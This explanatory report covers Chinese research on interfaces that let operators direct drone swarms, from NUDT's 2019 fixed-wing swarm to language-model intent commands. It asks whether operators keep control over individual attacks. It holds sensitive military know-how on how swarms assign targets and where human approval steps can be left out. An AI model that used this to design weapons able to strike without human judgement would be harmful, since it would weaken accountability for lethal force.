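# How Chinese Researchers Let Operators Direct Drone Swarms: Displays, Intent Commands, Gestures and Brain-Computer Interfaces

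## What is a human-swarm interface, and what would count as influence over an attack?

A human-swarm interface is the equipment and software that lets one person monitor and direct many drones or other robots at once. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves, so nobody has to pilot each one. Many drone light shows don't meet that definition, because each aircraft follows a path programmed beforehand. Armed forces are interested in using swarms to search large areas, overwhelm air defences and attack several targets together. Chinese researchers, above all at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, have built interfaces ranging from map displays and orders in words or sketches to gesture control and headsets that read brain activity. All of these give an operator some influence over the swarm, but not necessarily over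 a particular attack on a particular target, and film of drones in flight can't show whether the operator has that influence.

### Why one person cannot fly fifty drones

A joystick works for one aircraft because the pilot's attention never has to leave it. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, uses a notation from computer science to describe how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If n robots work independently and each needs the same attention, the effort is O(n), meaning that it rises in proportion to n. For example, if each drone needs ten seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for fifty before its performance slips, one person can keep about six going. Effort grows faster than the number of robots when they depend on one another and the software does not handle that dependence, as when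 several must push the same box.

An operator can avoid this problem with an O(1) command, which takes the same effort regardless of the number of robots, n. Drawing a search area on a map takes one action whether five robots respond or five hundred, as long as they avoid collisions and coordinate by themselves. Kolling and colleagues give weapons release as an example of an O(n) task, because the operator must authenticate each release in turn. Swarms are attractive because one person's effort doesn't grow with their size, but requiring a human decision on every attack makes that effort grow with the number of attacks. If each decision takes twenty seconds, the operator needs ten minutes to decide on thirty attacks.

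Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) make the same point from a military perspective in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. They argue that direct control of each unit in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive, so human control has to shift to the swarm as a whole. They illustrate this with Perdix, an American swarm of 103 very small drones that a military aircraft released in flight. Air Force planners at first wanted a flight plan for every drone. But the drones work out their paths as they go, so the planners had to learn to ask for "a box", a space within which the swarm would operate.

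The numbers have since gone up. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, cites a system that let one person supervise 174 ground and air vehicles. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the same person could judge.

### Watching and commanding

A human-swarm interface has two parts: monitoring, which brings information from the swarm to the operator, and commanding, which conveys the operator's intentions to the swarm. One part may work better than the other, and a display that is adequate for moving a swarm may be useless for judging a strike.

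The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes an experiment, not designed with weapons in mind, in which operators guided a swarm on a foraging task over three qualities of radio link. The poorest link sent the position of a single robot at each time step. The middle one sent only the swarm's estimated centre and average heading, and the richest sent every robot's position. Operators did as well with the middle link as with the richest. This suggests that a summary is often enough for steering, but a centre point and a heading don't show what any one drone's camera has found.

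Understanding a swarm also takes practice. In another study, people looked at simulated robots scattered among obstacles and chose whether to make them disperse or gather to cover as much ground as possible. Over 50 trials the share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%, so people can evidently learn how a swarm will react, though they still made mistakes with only two options. Delay on the communication link worsened performance in the foraging task, and a display that predicted the swarm's motion recovered only part of the loss. Barca regards delay as a major problem for military users in particular, since an enemy will often jam the radio.

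### Four ways to influence a swarm

Kolling and colleagues sorted the methods of commanding a swarm into four kinds, and Barca kept the same four when reviewing the following decade's work.

An operator can choose the swarm's behaviour from a library, for example by telling it to disperse and later to gather. The robots then carry out the behaviour themselves. This method needs little communication over the radio link, but the operator has to recognise each behaviour on the screen and know when to change it. In one study, a swarm moving into one formation could settle into a second one faster if the operator waited before ordering the change.

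Changing parameters means adjusting numbers in the running algorithm, such as the swarm's radius or the maximum distance between neighbours. The effect is indirect, because the new behaviour emerges from how the robots react to one another and to their surroundings. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also count limits on space and time as parameters, so the Perdix box is one.

When operators act on a swarm through its environment, that environment is usually virtual. The operator places a beacon on the map that attracts or repels any robot nearby, or lays down a digital "pheromone" that fades like an ant's scent trail. In simulation, operators have controlled up to 50,000 vehicles with such pheromones. When researchers compared beacons with a menu of behaviours on a foraging task, untrained people did better with the menu.

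The last method is to guide selected members, or leaders, and let the others respond. In one search for a radiation source, the operator drove a single robot that pushed its neighbours away or sent them in a set direction, and the swarms with a human guide outperformed a fully autonomous one. However, guiding leaders takes a good deal of the operator's attention, and Barca points out that an adversary can target them.

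All four methods act on the group. An operator can use any of them to send armed drones towards a village or away from it. None includes, by itself, a step in which a person looks at a target and accepts or refuses it, so designers have to add one. The American programme CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) has such a step. Its vehicles propose actions, and a supervisor approves them, rejects them or asks for more data. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report, however, that CODE's project manager does not regard it as a swarm.

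Most of this research is still small-scale. Barca found that most solutions had been tested only in simulation or with a few robots. Şiean, Grădinaru and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Human-Swarm Interaction*, narrowed 59 search results to nine relevant papers on directing drone swarms. All nine used gestures, and the median swarm had three drones.

### In, on and out of the loop

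Debates about autonomous weapons place the human in one of three positions. A person is *in the loop* when the machine waits for their decision before it acts, *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself but the person supervises and can step in, and *out of the loop* when the machine completes the action without any human step. The third position is close to the one described in the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft, *Rolling text* (2025), characterises such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

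The difference between having a human *in* the loop and *on* the loop is clearest when the radio link fails. A weapon that requires approval will not attack without the link, but one that proceeds unless somebody objects will continue, and its supervisor can no longer stop it.

People also move between these positions during a mission. Barca describes adaptive systems, in which software changes the level of autonomy by itself. This reduces a busy operator's workload, but it also means the software controls when the human stops making decisions. The same person can also be in the loop for the route, on the loop for the search and out of the loop for the attack, so "human in the loop" means little unless the task is specified.

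### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the human involvement that a weapon should keep. The campaign group Article 36 was using it by 2013. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no shared understanding of what it meant in practice, and Barca still lists achieving it in swarms as a significant challenge. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave the clearest reason for wanting it when it told the UN experts in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. In other words, it is hard to hold people to account for a death they could neither foresee nor prevent.

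Governments have agreed on wording but on little else. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a report that requires control and human judgement, as its chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. At the same meeting, Russia wanted to leave the forms of control to each state, while Austria insisted that humans always remain in control. China's delegate welcomed the report and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate for further work, but did not say how much control is enough. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the wording should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

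No treaty sets a threshold for judging an interface, and the review conference in November did not change that. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that states promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

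### A test for one attack

The argument from accountability is specific enough to yield a test all the same. If a person is to answer for an attack, that person needs to know what the target is and what is about to happen to it, and needs the power to decide otherwise. For any given attack, this comes to four questions:

- Can the operator see the target well enough to judge what it is?
- Can the operator understand what the swarm will do, and when?
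- Can the operator choose this attack or refuse it?
- Can the operator stop it in time once it is under way?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the operator has influence over the engagement, meaning one attack on one target, from detection to the weapon's effect. Steering means influencing the swarm's position, formation, task or area without deciding on each target. For cases in between, it helps to say which of the four answers is no. An "approve" button next to an unlabelled dot gives the operator a choice but no information to base it on. If a sharp video image appears only two seconds before impact, the operator has no time to use it.

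An invented mission shows the difference. An operator with forty armed drones draws a rectangle around six kilometres of road, selects "find and attack military vehicles" and sets a limit of thirty minutes. The drones spread out, and one camera picks up a truck, which the software classifies as military. The nearest drones coordinate to select one of them for the strike, and it dives. The operator's screen now shows thirty-nine dots instead of forty. The operator steered the swarm by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target, and could also have steered it by shrinking the rectangle or recalling every drone. A recall might have saved the truck, but only by luck, because the operator did not know the attack was coming.

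The operator would have influence over the attack if the software paused after classifying the truck, sent the operator the image, the planned attack and the time to impact, waited for approval, and kept an abort command available until shortly before the strike. The operator would not need a say in which drone dives, because influence over an engagement concerns the target and is compatible with leaving the flying entirely to software. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a similar division of labour, in which a human decides on the target and the swarm works out which unit should carry out the attack.

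A responsible military may not need the second version. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give good reasons to think that the final click gets too much attention. Before any launch, people have set objectives, gathered intelligence, analysed possible targets and decided which weapon to use under which conditions, so control is spread across all these steps. The box is not new either, since fighter crews already search assigned areas for targets that nobody has yet located. On this view, a commander who knows the area and the weapon and sets tight limits has exercised real control before the first drone takes off.

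The opposing view is that such control is only as good as the commander's forecast, since a truck that carried ammunition at noon may carry a family half an hour later. Swarms are even harder to forecast because their behaviour arises from interactions between the machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for deriving what the group will do from the rules each robot follows. Some experts conclude that people cannot meaningfully control a swarm, while others think that good design and modelling can make its behaviour predictable enough. In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's comparison of designs, the more sophisticated decentralised swarms cope better with jamming and losses but leave the operator less influence during the mission, so the swarm an army would most want in a serious war may be the hardest to stop.

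How much a mission-level decision settles about each attack depends largely on where the box is, how long the mission lasts and how distinct the targets are. The decision can settle nearly everything that matters if the swarm spends twenty minutes over open sea attacking warships that look like nothing else in the area, but it leaves most of that open if the swarm spends an afternoon over a town.

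## What does the operator of a Chinese research swarm see and command?

The best-documented Chinese example is a swarm of small fixed-wing drones that a team at NUDT flew in 2019. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole system, from each aircraft's rudder to the screens in the operator's vehicle. The system is now dated, and its 21 aircraft were about a tenth of the number in the 200-drone test of 2026. The team reported only formation flight and target tracking, with no weapons or attacks. But the paper follows an order through the system in enough detail to show where the operator's part ends.

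### Five layers, one of them for people

Liu and colleagues wanted a system that could grow to many aircraft and take on new kinds of mission without a redesign. They split it into five layers, so that engineers could work on one without needing to know the details of the others:

- The low-level control layer keeps a single aircraft flying. It moves the throttle and control surfaces to hold a given speed, height and heading.
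- The high-level control layer recognises targets and obstacles in camera images, plans a route and guides the aircraft along it.
- The coordination layer lets the aircraft negotiate over which of them does what.
- The communication layer carries messages among the aircraft and between them and the ground.
- The human interaction layer consists of the operator's displays and commands.

Each aircraft carries its own computers in a 450-gram box and makes its own decisions, with no central controller to coordinate the mission. The designers chose this so that the swarm could grow, but it leaves the operator no single place to approve the swarm's plan. The aircraft also can't stop in the air while the operator decides, because a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up. The main type cruised at 19 metres per second, so it would fly 190 metres while an operator thought for ten seconds.

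### Why an ordinary ground station would not do

A ground control station is the console from which an operator monitors and commands drones. Liu and colleagues name two existing ones, QGroundControl and Paparazzi, which let an operator supervise and control drones at the level of flight control. They argue that a large number of aircraft overwhelms the operator, who has too much to take in and too much to operate. For example, five readings from each of 21 aircraft would make 105 numbers to watch.

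They based this on their own field experience and did not measure anyone's workload. Other Chinese engineers were reaching similar conclusions with far fewer drones. In *An Implementation of Non-electronic Human-Swarm Interface*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2019) had one operator direct four or more drones. They concluded that, because human attention is limited, people should make only upper-level decisions such as the mission. *Multi-Channel Human-Machine Interactive System for Multiple UAVs' Control* (Wen, Zhang and Li, 2018), from an institute of the state aircraft maker AVIC, describes a console that combines touch, gesture and voice. In simulation, it let one operator control more than four drones at once.

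### What the operator sees and what the operator can order

To reduce overload, Liu and colleagues propose that the station analyse the aircraft's status and sensor data before the operator sees it, and highlight the results of interest. The operator should also be able to switch displays, panels and individual entries on and off.

This filtering lets an operator watch a large swarm, but it also makes the operator dependent on what the software highlights. The operator can look at the image of a truck highlighted as a military vehicle and disagree with the label. But the operator may never open the panel that shows a family standing beside the truck if the software fails to highlight them.

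Liu and colleagues recommend putting high-level commands such as "search targets", "track targets" or "develop formation" on the main panel. They note that these commands depend heavily on how much the swarm can do by itself, since a "search" button is useless if the aircraft can't divide up a search. They also suggest a voice assistant that would announce the situation and send commands, a simple forerunner of later systems that accept goals in ordinary speech.

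Operators could also queue commands. They might order a search of a valley, then the tracking of whatever the search finds, then a return in formation. The station sends each command only after the swarm has acknowledged the previous one. If the station detects an error, it triggers a failsafe, a response fixed in advance, though Liu and colleagues don't specify what the responses are. An acknowledgement confirms that an order has arrived, which is useful over an unreliable radio link, but it doesn't show how the aircraft will carry out the order. With a queue, the operator may also decide to have the swarm track something before anyone knows what it will find.

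All of these are recommendations for a swarm station. Liu and colleagues did not test them one by one on operators. They did build stations in three forms:

- The main station is mounted in a vehicle, with its own servers, communication equipment and backup power. Its screens show the state of the aircraft, what their sensors pick up, the terrain, and diagnostic information such as wind and the condition of the radio links.
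- A portable station with several screens is for places that a car can't easily reach, such as mountains and lakes.
- A tablet is for drone pilots, or for senior people who want to monitor the swarm.

Ground equipment can have far more computing power than any of the aircraft. Liu and colleagues proposed using servers, or even a data centre, to stitch the aircraft's pictures into a panorama or build a three-dimensional model of the area during the mission. Either would help an operator judge what surrounds a target, which a single camera image often can't show.

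### One order, from console to aircraft

Suppose the operator wants the swarm to track vehicles in a valley. The order specifies an area rather than a precise position because the targets move. An automated onboard program called the Commander receives the order and passes it to the right module. The Commander also checks that the other modules are working, and allows or forbids actions according to rules and the aircraft's current state. The order then goes through the steps below.

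| Step | What happens | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The operator chooses the type of mission and the area | The operator |
| Group formation | The Group Manager picks the aircraft that will work together, according to the mission and to which of them are in radio contact | The aircraft |
| Mission decomposition | The Mission Decomposer splits the mission into tasks | The aircraft, following a configuration that people set beforehand |
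| Task allocation | The Allocator decides which aircraft track which targets, and in what order | The aircraft |
| Conflict resolution | The Conflict Resolver looks for clashes and has the tasks reallocated if it finds any | The aircraft |
| Scheduling | The Task Scheduler starts each aircraft's tasks in turn | The aircraft |
| Execution | Each aircraft plans its route, searches, recognises a target and circles it | The aircraft |

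The engineers can have the Allocator assign tasks through something like an auction, in which aircraft bid for them, or by calculating the assignment that scores best on some measure. During the mission, the aircraft replan by themselves when certain conditions arise, and avoiding a collision takes priority over the mission.

The operator makes the first decision, and people have shaped the decomposition in advance. Liu and colleagues describe no later point at which the software sends a plan back for approval. The operator can watch the outcome because the station receives positions, status and images, but the displays they list don't include the assignment of aircraft to targets. An operator who sees three drones turn towards the same road might have to work out why.

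This division of labour is sensible for tracking. It would matter a good deal if the last task were an attack, because the aircraft would choose the target among themselves. In terms of the four questions about a single attack, the operator might be able to see the target but would have had no chance to choose or refuse it.

The same design could probably include a step for the operator's approval. The Task Scheduler already distinguishes between tasks that must finish before the next one starts, which Liu and colleagues call blocking, and tasks that only have to begin. A designer could add a blocking task that waits for approval between recognising a target and doing anything to it, and the aircraft would circle until the operator answered. Liu and colleagues don't propose this, and their missions didn't require it.

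### Three radio links, one of them for accidents

The radio system also affects what an operator can see and stop. A separate ground link for every aircraft would overload the system as the swarm grew, so Liu and colleagues sent different kinds of traffic over different channels.

Commands, positions and messages between aircraft travel over a low-delay radio channel. Radios of this kind have a range of more than ten kilometres but carry around 100 kilobits per second. If 21 aircraft shared that equally, each would get less than five kilobits per second, enough for a position and an altitude but not for usable video. Images and video therefore use another channel, which has more capacity and allows more delay. An operator's order may reach the swarm sooner than the swarm's pictures reach the operator. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the delay, but anyone trying to stop an attack based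 on a video image would need to know them.

The remaining channel is a manual remote-control link to each aircraft. The swarm doesn't use it in normal operation. It protects the aircraft in an accident by letting a pilot take over a drone whose software has failed.

The manual link is the only part of the system that gives a person direct command of a single drone. If the aircraft were armed, a pilot could in principle use it as a veto, pulling one of them away from a target, but would first have to know that this drone, out of 21, was about to do something wrong. The link doesn't provide that warning, and one pilot can fly only one or two aircraft by hand. Pulling a drone away might not save the target either, because the task is assigned to the group. Software that reallocates work when something goes wrong might give the abandoned task to a nearby drone unless somebody had also withdrawn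 the order.

### What the 2019 swarm did in the air

The team flew the system over an area of five square kilometres. The main aircraft had a wingspan of 1.8 metres and could fly for about an hour.

In the largest test, 21 aircraft flew in three groups of seven. Each group had two leaders and five followers. The leaders followed planned paths in step with each other, and the followers held a position relative to their leader. To change the formation, the software planned new paths for the leaders and gave the followers new relative positions, so nobody had to redirect each aircraft individually.

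The aircraft took off one after another, and all 21 were in the air 110.43 seconds after the launch command. That is one launch every 5.25 seconds, compared with 33.5 seconds for an earlier system that flew up to 50 fixed-wing drones. Landing took longer, at 21.71 seconds per aircraft, and the whole flight lasted about 21 minutes.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the swarm became less orderly as it grew. They measured each aircraft's distance from its intended position, averaged over all the aircraft and the whole flight. The error stayed near 10 metres with 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 aircraft, which is good evidence that the swarm can fly about as accurately with 21 aircraft as with 3. This error does not measure how accurately the swarm located targets, and being 10 metres off matters differently when locating a building than when holding a place in formation.

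The tracking test was much smaller, but it bears more directly on an operator's influence over an attack. Three aircraft filmed the ground, and their software detected and recognised a target. They combined their estimates of its position, then circled it at a radius of 100 metres, spaced 120 degrees apart. The designers wanted several angles because obstacles can block a drone's view, as a building did at one point in the test. At cruising speed a full circle takes about 33 seconds, so a lone drone could lose sight of a target for a good part of each lap. Three drones give an operator a much better chance of seeing what the target is, but software did the recognising in this test, and Liu and colleagues don't mention an operator confirming the result.

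The researchers believed their work was the first to demonstrate formation flight and target tracking by fixed-wing drones within one architecture, and the flights were impressive engineering. But they reported figures only for the aircraft. They did not record how many people ran the station, what those people noticed, or how quickly they could intervene.

### Newer displays, and what they tested on people

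Later Chinese researchers have paid more attention to the operator. For *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and then designed screens for controlling a large swarm of mixed drone types, including a panel for AI assistance. They assessed this low-fidelity prototype, an early draft of the interface, by heuristic evaluation, in which assessors check an interface against a list of usability principles.

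Overall satisfaction was 89%, but the problems that Wang and colleagues listed are more informative. The visibility of alerts scored lowest, at 3.67, and was the only problem they rated as medium rather than minor in severity. The size, colour and position of the warnings did not make them stand out enough, and the researchers suggested adding sound. Users also couldn't choose which information the screens displayed, or how much of it. Liu and colleagues had recommended both highlighting and selectable panels five years earlier, so these features are evidently hard to get right. The evaluation also found that the interface did little to prevent mistakes, and Wang and colleagues suggested disabling a control before the operator could make a wrong setting with it.

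Researchers have to test operators under load to learn whether they would notice a critical alert in time to act on it, which a satisfaction score can't show. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did so for manned-unmanned teaming, in which the crew of a piloted aircraft directs several drones. They overloaded participants in a simulation and tried to relieve them by blurring the background of the situation map and adjusting its light-dark contrast. Medium contrast worked best throughout, with a slight or moderate blur under lower load and a moderate or strong blur under higher load.

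The technique suits an operator who is steering, because the drones and their routes stand out. It's riskier for an operator judging a strike, because the map's background may contain a school or road junction that makes the attack unacceptable. Based on these findings, the display would hide most of that background when the operator was busiest.

*Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of operating such a display. Participants carried out nine tasks, first with buttons and then with touch gestures, voice or both. Touch and voice input did significantly better than buttons, judged by performance, eye movements and participants' own ratings. Touch combined with voice was best for switching between windows, and touch alone for moving or closing them. The tasks included checking whether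 a drone had reached its area, looking up another drone's payload and finding information about weapons. None involved accepting or refusing an attack, so the results show how quickly people can reach information but not how well they use it to make decisions.

Researchers in the armed forces are also working on information overload. In *A Design and Evaluation of Situation Display Human-Computer Interface*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2025) at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an proposed three layouts for the main screen, meant to avoid showing combat personnel more information than they could absorb. In *Evaluation of Intelligent Auxiliary Information Presentation Mode for Collaborative Flight Formation*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) at Beihang University used a simulated formation to compare four ways of presenting supporting information. The four differed in how much information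 they showed and how dynamically they showed it.

Having too little to do can be as harmful as having too much. Operators who supervise drones from the ground often spend long, monotonous periods waiting, and they make mistakes when their minds wander. In *Operator Distraction Detection for UAV Ground Monitoring Missions*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 22 participants supervise a simulated search by several drones while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. The researchers wanted to detect distraction without first calibrating the tracker to each person, and early results suggest this is feasible. A station could use such a signal to alert an inattentive supervisor. This matters most when the supervisor is on the loop, because the system then acts unless the supervisor objects, which a distracted person does not do.

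### Maps in the air

Augmented reality, which adds computer images to a person's view of the real surroundings, is another way to display a mission. In *An Augmented Reality Interaction Interface for Autonomous Drone*, Liu and Shen (2020) of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology projected the three-dimensional map that a drone was building onto a physical surface in front of the operator. The operator could then use head gaze and a hand gesture to set a "target" on the map, meaning a destination. They worked with a single drone.

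In *UAV swarm regular geometric formation transformation* (2022), researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University controlled a swarm's changes of formation from a tablet or in virtual reality, which replaces the operator's view entirely. They tested the method with palm-sized quadrotors tracked by a motion-capture system, and fitted 17 to 20 of them onto a single radio channel. The operator told the swarm what shape to take, so this too was steering.

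Neither project shows how many drones a person can follow in such a display. The best recent evidence comes from a civilian building-inspection experiment outside China. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots wore a headset showing a miniature 3D model of the site and supervised simulated fleets of up to 15 drones. They could take manual control of only one drone at a time, while the others continued on their own.

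An early version of the display zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it automatically. Pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler. Anyone examining one target while thirty-nine other drones kept flying would face the same conflict. The pilots kept a good picture of the situation with five to ten drones. With more than that, they stopped following the whole fleet and responded to problems as they arose. Pilots who work this way see mainly what the software flags. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and military operators might do better with training.

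## What happens when the operator states a goal in words or sketches?

The designers of NUDT's 2019 station recommended a panel of commands such as "search targets", which would limit operators to the orders a programmer had already put there. Newer Chinese systems accept a goal in ordinary speech or typing, sometimes with a mark drawn on an image. Most of them rely on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can interpret a request and write a plan or computer code. These orders are intent-level commands, which state a goal and leave the swarm to work out the actions. The software takes over some of the operator's work and also decides things that the operator never mentioned.

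### From a sentence to a flight plan

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, describe the whole process for a system built at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. In their example, a rescuer wants two drones to check a collapsed red-roofed building for signs of life while another relays the radio signal. With ordinary controls, the rescuer has to find the building's coordinates, plan two routes, switch on the thermal cameras, position the relay drone and then watch all three. With the new system, the rescuer says it in a sentence, and the order goes through five steps:

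1. The software interprets the request. It turns speech into text and combines this with the camera images, any marks the operator has drawn, the earlier conversation and the state of the drones. The language model then fills in a form with fields for the task, target, priority, constraints and area.
2. It fills in what the request leaves out, using a store of drone performance data and standard rescue tactics.
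3. It splits the mission into tasks, assigns them to drones, puts them in order and writes a program.
4. The operator checks the plan, which appears as a short summary, with the model's reasoning and the code also available. If the operator rejects it and says why, the objection becomes a constraint on the next plan.
5. The drones execute the program, but only after the operator has confirmed it.

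A drawn mark helps mostly with the first step. A ring around a building identifies it better than a phrase like "the red-roofed one", and a path drawn with a finger, or in some experiments by gaze, sets the route. Neither mark specifies what the drones should do when they arrive.

GenSwarm, from Westlake University in Hangzhou and partners including Beihang University, goes further and writes new behaviour for a group of robots from a typed instruction. In *GenSwarm* (2026), Ji, Chen and colleagues give the example of robots that must surround a moving "prey" by spacing themselves evenly around a circle. The language model derived six constraints from the instruction, including a minimum distance between robots, although the instruction did not mention collisions. That addition is sensible, but it came from the model's general knowledge of such tasks and not from the user.

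GenSwarm then writes the code, and a language model reviews it. The system runs the code in simulation, where another model evaluates a video of the result, and then sends the code to small wheeled robots. A person can ask for changes, such as a smaller circle, but the process doesn't need anyone's approval. The robots' own software caps their speed and limits each robot's sensing to a radius of one metre, regardless of the generated code.

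The system succeeded in 81% of 1,000 simulated trials across ten tasks. In a separate comparison on six tasks, it succeeded in 74% of trials with the automatic video review and 71% without it, so the review added little. In one task, the test for success covered only part of the instruction. The robots were told to gather as quickly as possible without colliding, but a trial counted as a success if every robot ended up close enough to its nearest neighbour. Robots that collided on the way or gathered in two separate clumps would have passed.

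Other Chinese teams have built similar systems in simulation. *A real-time decision-making method for USV swarm area coverage* describes uncrewed boats that patrol a group of islands, following orders given in ordinary language, with average success rates above 80% on long missions and above 70% in handling unexpected events. Gan, Dong and colleagues turn rescue orders into instructions for drones that restore communications after an earthquake or flood (*Intent-Driven UAV Swarm Network for Emergency Disaster Relief*, 2026). Zou, Ding and colleagues at Zhejiang University and an AVIC design institute use general-purpose models such as DeepSeek to interpret orders and allocate a swarm's tasks (*Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*).

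### How a pilot would pass tasks to drones

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, the person giving the orders is also flying an aircraft. Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024), at Beihang and the research academy of the defence electronics group CETC, review the field in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*. Some drones still need two or more people on the ground to run them. The reviewers argue that remote control from a ground station can't keep up with a fast-changing battle, and they expect control to move into the air.

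In one mission model, a command centre draws up the battle plan and a ground station plans the drones' part in advance. The drones and the crewed aircraft fly to the combat area, where the crewed aircraft takes over and directs the drones in searching and attacking. The pilot could give spoken orders and hear spoken reports, which leaves both hands free, or use touch displays, gestures or gaze. How much the pilot delegates depends on the drones' autonomy, which ranges from merely supporting the crewed aircraft to making their own decisions and working with it as equals.

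Lv and colleagues found no complete theory of how a pilot and drones could reach the same understanding of a situation, very little research on handling unexpected events, and no agreed way to measure how well people and machines interact. The first gap is the most serious for intent-level commands, because an order in a few words works only if both sides understand the situation in roughly the same way.

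Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework*, tried a language model in this role. The researchers, from Beihang and AVIC's Chengdu aircraft company, simulated a pilot leading two drones against two enemy fighters. The pilot typed orders in free wording, and the model matched each order to one of eight numbered manoeuvres loaded before the flight, such as searching in a given direction or launching a missile at a given target. This is much more restrictive than writing new code, because the model can't invent a manoeuvre, though it can pick the wrong one. In their example prompt, however, the researchers request only the number of the best match and include no "none of these" option, so an order that fits nothing on the list might still trigger a listed manoeuvre.

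To launch a missile, a drone turns towards the target, locks its radar on and requests the pilot's authorisation. It fires only if the pilot agrees. This step gives the pilot a real choice about each attack, which the NUDT chain of 2019 did not include. In the simulation, the pilot authorised a launch by each drone, and missiles hit both enemy aircraft. But the pilot had to judge radar contacts tens of kilometres away, and the simulation paused whenever the pilot typed an order. Shi and colleagues also did not account for the model's response time. Their single demonstration therefore can't show whether a pilot in a real fight would have time to decide.

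The three best-described systems compare as follows. None comes from NUDT, and none flew real drones.

| System | Input | What the software produces | Vehicles | Reported success | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji, Hu and colleagues | Speech and marks on images | A form, then a plan and code | 3 simulated drones | 94% of 100 missions | Required before the plan runs |
| Ji, Chen and colleagues | Typed text | Constraints, a set of skills, then code | Simulated and real wheeled robots | 81% of 1,000 simulated trials | Optional |
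| Shi and colleagues | Typed text | A choice from eight manoeuvres | 2 simulated drones and a crewed aircraft | One successful mission, no rate | Required before each missile launch |

### "Search this valley and track vehicles"

Suppose an operator gives this order to a system like the one from Northwestern Polytechnical University. The sentence fills three of the form's five fields. The task is to search and then track, the target is vehicles, and the area is the valley. It says nothing about priority or constraints, and even the three completed fields leave a good deal open:

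- Where does the valley end: at the foot of the slopes, at the ridge line or somewhere up the side valleys?
- What counts as a vehicle? The word could cover tractors, motorcycles, ambulances, parked cars and burnt-out wrecks.
- How sure must the software be that it has found one before a drone starts to follow it?
- Which vehicles come first if there are more of them than drones?
- Should a drone that finds a vehicle stay with it, or leave it to finish the search?
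- May a drone follow a vehicle out of the valley?
- How close may the drones fly, and does it matter if people on the ground notice them?
- If the driver gets out and walks away, does the drone follow the driver or the vehicle?
- Who receives the vehicles' positions, and what may they do with them?
- When does the mission end, and what should the drones do if they lose the radio link first?

If each of these ten questions had only two possible answers, the same sentence could describe 1,024 different missions. Someone who attended the briefing would answer most of them without thinking. The software has to fill in the answers from its stored tactics, the language model's general knowledge or a default setting.

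Most of the answers hardly matter for a traffic survey. They matter much more if the positions go to an artillery unit, because the meaning of "vehicle" then helps determine who gets shelled, and the operator would have said nothing about that beyond the one word.

### What the operator gains

The best Chinese evidence for these commands comes from Ji, Hu and colleagues. They recruited ten drone operators, from novices to experts, for simulated rescue missions in an area two kilometres square. Of the three drones, one mapped obstacles, one searched for survivors with an infrared camera, and one kept up the radio link. A mission failed if, for example, a drone hit an obstacle, lost contact or entered a zone of strong wind. Each operator tried each of four methods in ten scenes, which gave 100 missions per method.

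| Method | Missions that succeeded | Survivors found | Average mission time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 seconds | 71.2 |
| Language model without stored tactics or worked examples | 11% | 68.5% | 393 seconds | 68.5 |
| Full planner, no human review | 62% | 79.8% | 387 seconds | 42.8 |
| Full planner with human review | 94% | 94.8% | 463 seconds | 28.3 |

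The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task felt. With the full system, missions took about a third as long as when operators wrote the code themselves, and the work felt far less demanding. But writing and debugging a program by hand is a weak baseline, since few rescue teams would direct drones that way in an emergency. A good map display, where the operator draws a box and presses "search", would have been a stronger baseline. The results show that describing a mission is easier than programming it, but they don't show how much easier it is than using such a display.

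Changing the mission is also simpler. An operator who hears a weather warning can tell the system to avoid the northwest quadrant, and it will replan. Response time depends on what the software has to produce, though. GenSwarm took about six minutes to write its code and two more to revise it after a comment. A truck at 60 kilometres per hour covers six kilometres in six minutes, so a swarm chasing one would need behaviours prepared in advance, like those of Shi and colleagues.

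### Whose intent does the swarm carry out?

The main objection to intent-level commands is that the software fills in whatever intent the operator leaves out. A Chinese patent application, *AI intelligent agent for unmanned cluster task planning*, recognises this problem and lists "deviation of user intention" among the faults of general-purpose models when they plan for swarms.

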